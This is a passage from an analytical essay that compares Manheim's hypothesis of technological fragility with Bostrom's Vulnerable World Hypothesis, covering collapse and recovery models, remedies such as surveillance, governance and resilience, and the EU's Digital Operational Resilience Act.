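None of the failures above met all of Manheim's conditions for collapse. In particular, people could always repair or replace what had failed before the disruption became permanent. A much larger failure might overwhelm their ability to do this, but the cases don't show how large it would have to be.

Arnscheidt and colleagues describe a more plausible route to global catastrophe than a single cascade. In their account, a fragile global system could turn a pandemic or a war that people would otherwise survive fairly well into something much worse. They point out that early research often neglected this vulnerability and attributed the risk from an asteroid or a changing climate to the hazard alone.

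They also discuss synchronous failure, a theory that human activity is growing in scale and becoming more connected and less diverse. According to the theory, these trends make three things more likely: stresses that build up slowly and then cause sudden change, several stresses at once, and cascades from one system to another. Manheim's argument includes all three in some form, but he says less about how they might combine.

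Researchers have also applied this theory to the collapse of societies around the eastern Mediterranean at the end of the Bronze Age, over 3,000 years ago. If the theory explains that collapse, interdependence was dangerous long before modern technology. But people survived and built new societies, so the collapse did not lead to extinction.

Arnscheidt and colleagues note that research on systemic risk usually deals with smaller catastrophes than research on global catastrophic risk does. Their framework is meant to connect the two fields, and they say it isn't a complete causal model. It makes systemic catastrophe easier to think about, but it doesn't provide the missing evidence that ordinary failures will grow into one.

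### Would anyone survive?

Extinction requires a further step, which Manheim tried to establish only in his 2018 preprint. He argued there that if a self-sufficient group survived a food collapse, others would fight over its supplies.

The argument has a serious gap, because conflict over supplies may change who survives without killing everyone. Raiders who capture a group's food can eat it. Even if 99.9 percent of eight billion people died, eight million would still be alive. For everyone to die, the fighting would have to destroy the supplies, or the land, seeds and skills that people need to produce more. It would also have to reach isolated groups everywhere, even as the collapse made fuel and transport scarce.

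Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue similarly in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that global disruption caused by AI does not imply collapse, and that collapse does not imply extinction, partly because people live in many places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees. An argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail.

Their distinction applies to Manheim's hypothesis even though he isn't writing about AI. They express the chance of reaching an existential outcome through a catastrophe as

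p × (1 − Q),

where p is the chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance of avoiding every existential outcome if it happens. Manheim's hypothesis is about p. Even if collapse became certain, a Q of 90 percent would mean a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe. To argue for a higher figure, Manheim would need evidence that people couldn't recover.

Sienicki and Sienicki count a collapse as existential if humanity goes extinct, or if people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilization. They warn that a long collapse isn't necessarily permanent. A society that hasn't recovered after a century might still do so later.

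Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated collapse and recovery over the next 1,000 years. They ran ten scenarios 200 times each, and in seven of them civilization collapsed in every run. This result follows largely from the assumptions, so it isn't strong support for a fragile world.

In the model, a civilization uses up its resources at a fixed rate and collapses when they run out. It can also collapse from a random hazard that is equally likely every year. In the Deus Ex Machina scenario, for example, there is no random hazard, and civilization starts with 900 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year. At that rate the resources last about 692 years, and the simulated collapses came after an average of about 689 years.

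The model can't test Manheim's hypothesis because the level of technology has no effect on the chance of collapse. It also can't test whether humanity would recover, because its rules restore some of the resources after a waiting period, so recovery always begins. Blanco and colleagues say that their values for collapse and recovery are assumptions.

The simulations do show that the next collapse comes sooner when each recovery restores only a small share of the original resources. In one scenario, civilization collapsed nearly ten times in 1,000 years. EA Forum contributors raise a similar worry about a series of increasingly difficult recoveries.

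Repeated collapses could also make a permanent loss likely, even if recovery usually succeeds. If each collapse had a 10 percent chance of being permanent, the chance of a permanent one within seven collapses would be about 52 percent. But the actual chance can't be estimated from past cases, because no global industrial civilization has ever collapsed.

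## Resilience and surveillance as remedies

### Bostrom's four routes to stability

Even if the Vulnerable World Hypothesis is true, people could prevent devastation by changing the conditions that make it likely. Bostrom considers four ways to do this: restricting technological development, narrowing the range of human motives, making preventive policing extremely effective, and establishing effective global governance.

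Manheim expects little from stopping or redirecting technological development. Stopping it would mean ending almost all invention everywhere, and he thinks the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does support slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make nuclear weapons easier to build. But he doesn't think this would solve the problem if a danger lasts and nobody can find a good defense.

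Changing people's motives would have to be extremely thorough to reduce the risk much. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization might reduce the Type-1 risk, from weapons that almost anyone can make, by only 5 or 10 percent. The estimate is low because nobody knows how destructive such a weapon would be. If one attacker could kill everyone, having 500 willing attackers instead of a thousand would hardly matter.

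The remaining remedies are policing and governance. Bostrom illustrates extreme policing with an imaginary "High-tech Panopticon," in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around their neck. Its cameras and microphones record constantly, and AI software sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Bostrom made the name sound Orwellian on purpose. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP.

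He also argues that waiting for a clear danger could be a mistake, because a system like this would take many years to build, but a newly published discovery might leave only days or hours to act. Governments could build the system early and leave it mostly unused, though he admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism."

Bostrom treats the possibility of a black ball as one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, but he doesn't conclude that governments should build such a surveillance system. He says his paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments, and he leaves out most of the objections because they are already well known. He suggests that it may be prudent to start with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in certain biology labs.

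### What Manheim recommends

Manheim accepts two of these four routes. He writes that restricting technological development and establishing effective global governance would plausibly greatly reduce the risk from fragility, as they would in Bostrom's scenarios. But he says that preventive policing and making people's goals and motives less varied would not reduce it. A fragile world can collapse without anyone intending harm. The police would have no reason to stop a farmer from buying irrigation software or an engineer from removing a spare server.

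Manheim also recommends investing explicitly in technologies that promote resilience. For other technologies, he wants more thought about how they could fail and how that would affect the systems around them. He also recommends cheap measures to reduce the risk, including finding and reducing existing fragility.

Manheim says that policing doesn't help against fragility. He never says that it would fail against homemade weapons or that resilience should replace it there, and he leaves open which dangers are most likely, most important or easiest to reduce. His claim is therefore narrower than a general preference for resilience over surveillance, although he encourages the broader reading by promising in his introduction conclusions "strikingly different from, or even exactly contrary to" Bostrom's.

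Manheim's advice on research is also close to Bostrom's idea of speeding up protective technology. Both require a research funder to know whether an invention is dangerous. The main difference is that Manheim's advice also requires the funder to know what will come to depend on the invention.

Restricting technology is harder when the aim is to reduce fragility, because fragility can come from inventions that are each harmless on their own. A government can discourage research on laser enrichment of uranium, but to limit fragility it would have to slow innovation in general, which Bostrom considers unrealistic, or restrict how people combine technologies and come to rely on them. Manheim doesn't say which he has in mind.

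The table compares the remedies. Most of the Type-0 entries are inferences from Bostrom's definition, because he says little about that type. The entries for resilience against his four types are also inferences, because neither paper assesses it.

| Danger | Restricting technology | Changing motives | Preventive policing | Global governance | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1: easy mass destruction | Buys time | Helps little | Essential | Needed if some states won't police | Limits the damage |
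| Type-2a: incentives for powerful actors to attack | Buys time | Helps if a few powerful states change | Unclear, could backfire | Essential | Limits the damage |
| Type-2b: many small harms | Buys time | Helps little | Needed only if the harm is very hard to observe | Makes every state do its part | Raises the amount of harm people can withstand |
| Type-0: hidden danger | Helps if someone suspects the danger | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Helps little, since people are already coordinated | Depends on the accident |
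| Fragility | Plausibly helps greatly | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Plausibly helps greatly | Reduces it directly |

### Is fragility a case of Type-2b?

Manheim calls fragility a fifth possibility, but his own comparison with climate change suggests that it might be a case of Type-2b.

If all firms and states could coordinate perfectly, they could prevent extreme global warming by agreeing to cut emissions enough. They could also agree to pay for more backups against fragility, which would remove the part of the risk that comes from underinvestment, but they would still be exposed to weaknesses that nobody had found.

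This remaining risk is more like Type-0, in which well-coordinated people cause a disaster by accident, except that fragility comes from a combination of technologies rather than a single one. Fragility therefore seems to be a mixture of Type-2b and Type-0. It's reasonable to call it a fifth type, since Manheim considers hidden weaknesses critical to his argument, but much of it is a familiar problem of incentives.

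To the extent that fragility is Type-2b, Bostrom and Manheim disagree less than it seems. Bostrom says Type-2b dangers don't require more surveillance unless the destructive behavior is very hard to observe. In his global warming example, governments can punish polluters afterwards, and it doesn't matter much if a few go unpunished. He would rely on global governance to make reluctant states cooperate, and Manheim also thinks governance would help.

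However, fragility might fall under Bostrom's exception, because shared dependencies are often hard to see and punishing a firm after civilization has collapsed would be useless. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković suggests that a totalitarian state might be especially good at dealing with Type-2b dangers, because its surveillance would probably notice any coordinated or prolonged social process. But finding hidden fragility requires monitoring firms and infrastructure rather than people's private lives. For example, regulators could find a shared supplier by asking firms for their purchasing records, without putting cameras on every employee.

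### What each remedy misses

Resilience has limits against deliberate attacks. Bostrom describes a scenario in which five semi-skilled people working for a year could make a biological agent that kills billions after a single release. Spare suppliers and backup servers wouldn't stop them, but other forms of resilience, such as better air filtration and outbreak monitoring, could save lives after the release. Bostrom supports both measures. But if the agent spread quickly enough, only stopping the attackers before the release would prevent devastation.

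Policing may be more useful in a fragile world than Manheim suggests. He doesn't consider sabotage. If one supplier's failure could disable a whole economy, someone could attack that supplier. Fragility would then make the people Bostrom worries about more dangerous, because they could cause a catastrophe without a weapon of mass destruction.

Manheim's statement that policing doesn't reduce the risk is too strong if some of the shocks are deliberate. Suppose, for illustration, that accidents and sabotage each have a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a collapse. Policing that stopped all sabotage would lower the chance of collapse within 1,000 years from about 86 percent to 63 percent. Manheim is right that this wouldn't make the system less fragile, and if fragility kept growing, an accident would still eventually be enough to cause a collapse.

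Global governance, which Manheim and Bostrom both favor in some form, could also create fragility. Bostrom concedes that it could produce a world order with a "single point of failure," since a harmful ideology or interest group might capture a world government and never allow alternatives. His concern is political, but technical rules could create the same problem. If a global regulator made every power grid use the same safety software, a flaw in that software could disable all of them. A regulator would do better to require a level of reliability and let operators achieve it in different ways.

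### A resilience law in practice

The EU already monitors shared suppliers in the financial sector under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, Regulation 2022/2554, which has applied since January 17, 2025. The act covers 20 kinds of financial organizations, including banks, insurers, payment firms and stock exchanges, along with the companies that provide their technology services. Some small firms are exempt.

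The law requires financial firms to manage their technology risks, keep backups separate from the systems they protect, test their systems and report major incidents. At least every three years, firms selected by regulators also undergo a harder test in which testers imitate real attackers on live systems.

The rules on suppliers are the most relevant to Manheim's argument. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts for technology services. Before signing a contract for an important function, the firm must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already depends heavily on it. The firm also needs a plan for leaving the supplier. Regulators can combine the registers to discover that many banks rely on one company, even if no bank knows what the others buy. Carmakers had no such overview in 2011, when they learned that their paint suppliers all used the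 same pigment factory.

The EU's three financial supervisory authorities decide which suppliers are critical, based partly on how much damage a large failure would do and how easily customers could switch. In November 2025 they named the first 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. For each supplier, one of the authorities leads oversight and can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes.

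A supplier that refuses to provide information can face daily fines of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The authority can't fine a supplier for rejecting its recommendations, but it can publicize an unjustified rejection. As a last resort, national regulators can make financial firms stop using the service. That threat may not be very credible against a dominant cloud provider, because moving many banks at once could cause the kind of disruption the law is supposed to prevent.

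The law also doesn't limit how many firms may use the same supplier or require firms to use more than one, so it can reveal a dangerous dependency without removing it. CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed millions of computers in 2024, was not among the first 19 suppliers designated as critical. Because the law covers technology services for finance, it doesn't address a bank's dependence on the power grid or a farm's dependence on remote servers. Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, sets cybersecurity requirements in sectors such as energy, transport and health, but it doesn't create a similar EU-level overseer for the suppliers those sectors share.

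Even with these gaps, the law shows that governments can look for hidden dependencies without anything like the Panopticon. Manheim's hypothesis would call for much more ambitious oversight, which would extend across sectors and countries and give regulators the power to make firms reduce the dependencies it uncovers.

### How other researchers have responded

Manheim's hypothesis has received little direct criticism, and no full reply seems to have been published. Arnscheidt and colleagues make the most use of it. They cite Manheim to support their claims that critical infrastructure may be impossible to replace and that complexity is often irreversible. They also describe a thought experiment in which someone ties together 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Each ladder becomes much less likely to fall, but if they fall, they all fall at once. This illustrates Manheim's worry well, but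 Arnscheidt and colleagues don't test whether the risk keeps growing.

Ćirković mentions Manheim only once, in a list of people who have critically discussed Bostrom's suggestions. Ćirković proposes two additions to those suggestions, mapping possible technologies in advance and keeping people from becoming willing to destroy civilization. He argues that totalitarianism radicalizes people in this way, and names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after suffering in the Cultural Revolution. If he is right, heavy surveillance could create more of the attackers it is meant to stop.

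Ćirković's map of technologies could also help with fragility if it showed which technologies depend on which. But he wants it mainly to locate black balls, and a map of possible inventions wouldn't show which suppliers a particular country relies on.

Other critics of Bostrom share some of Manheim's doubts. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023), who don't cite Manheim, object that Bostrom's reasoning leads to "pervasive planetary surveillance" and warn that a global security elite could pursue its own interests in humanity's name. Ćirković thinks they partly misunderstand Bostrom, whose proposed measures become more extreme only as the threat does.

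Their criticism could also apply to resilience policy. They argue that security measures spread more easily when aimed at risks, which can be distant and uncertain, than when aimed at direct threats. Fragility is a risk of this kind, so a government could use it to justify controlling almost any industry.

Hobson and Corry are mainly responding to Sears (2020), whose *Existential Security* proposes a security policy centered on the survival of humankind. Sears argues that treating threats to humanity as matters of national security could make those threats worse. This is a reason to prefer international cooperation, which Manheim also thinks would help, but it doesn't address whether technology makes civilization fragile.

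Ćirković includes Liedo and Rueda's *In Defense of Posthuman Vulnerability* (2021) in the same list as Manheim, but their main argument doesn't help decide between surveillance and resilience. They argue that people could use technology to enhance themselves without denying that humans are vulnerable. By vulnerability they mean people's exposure to harm and their need for one another, which they consider unavoidable even for enhanced humans.
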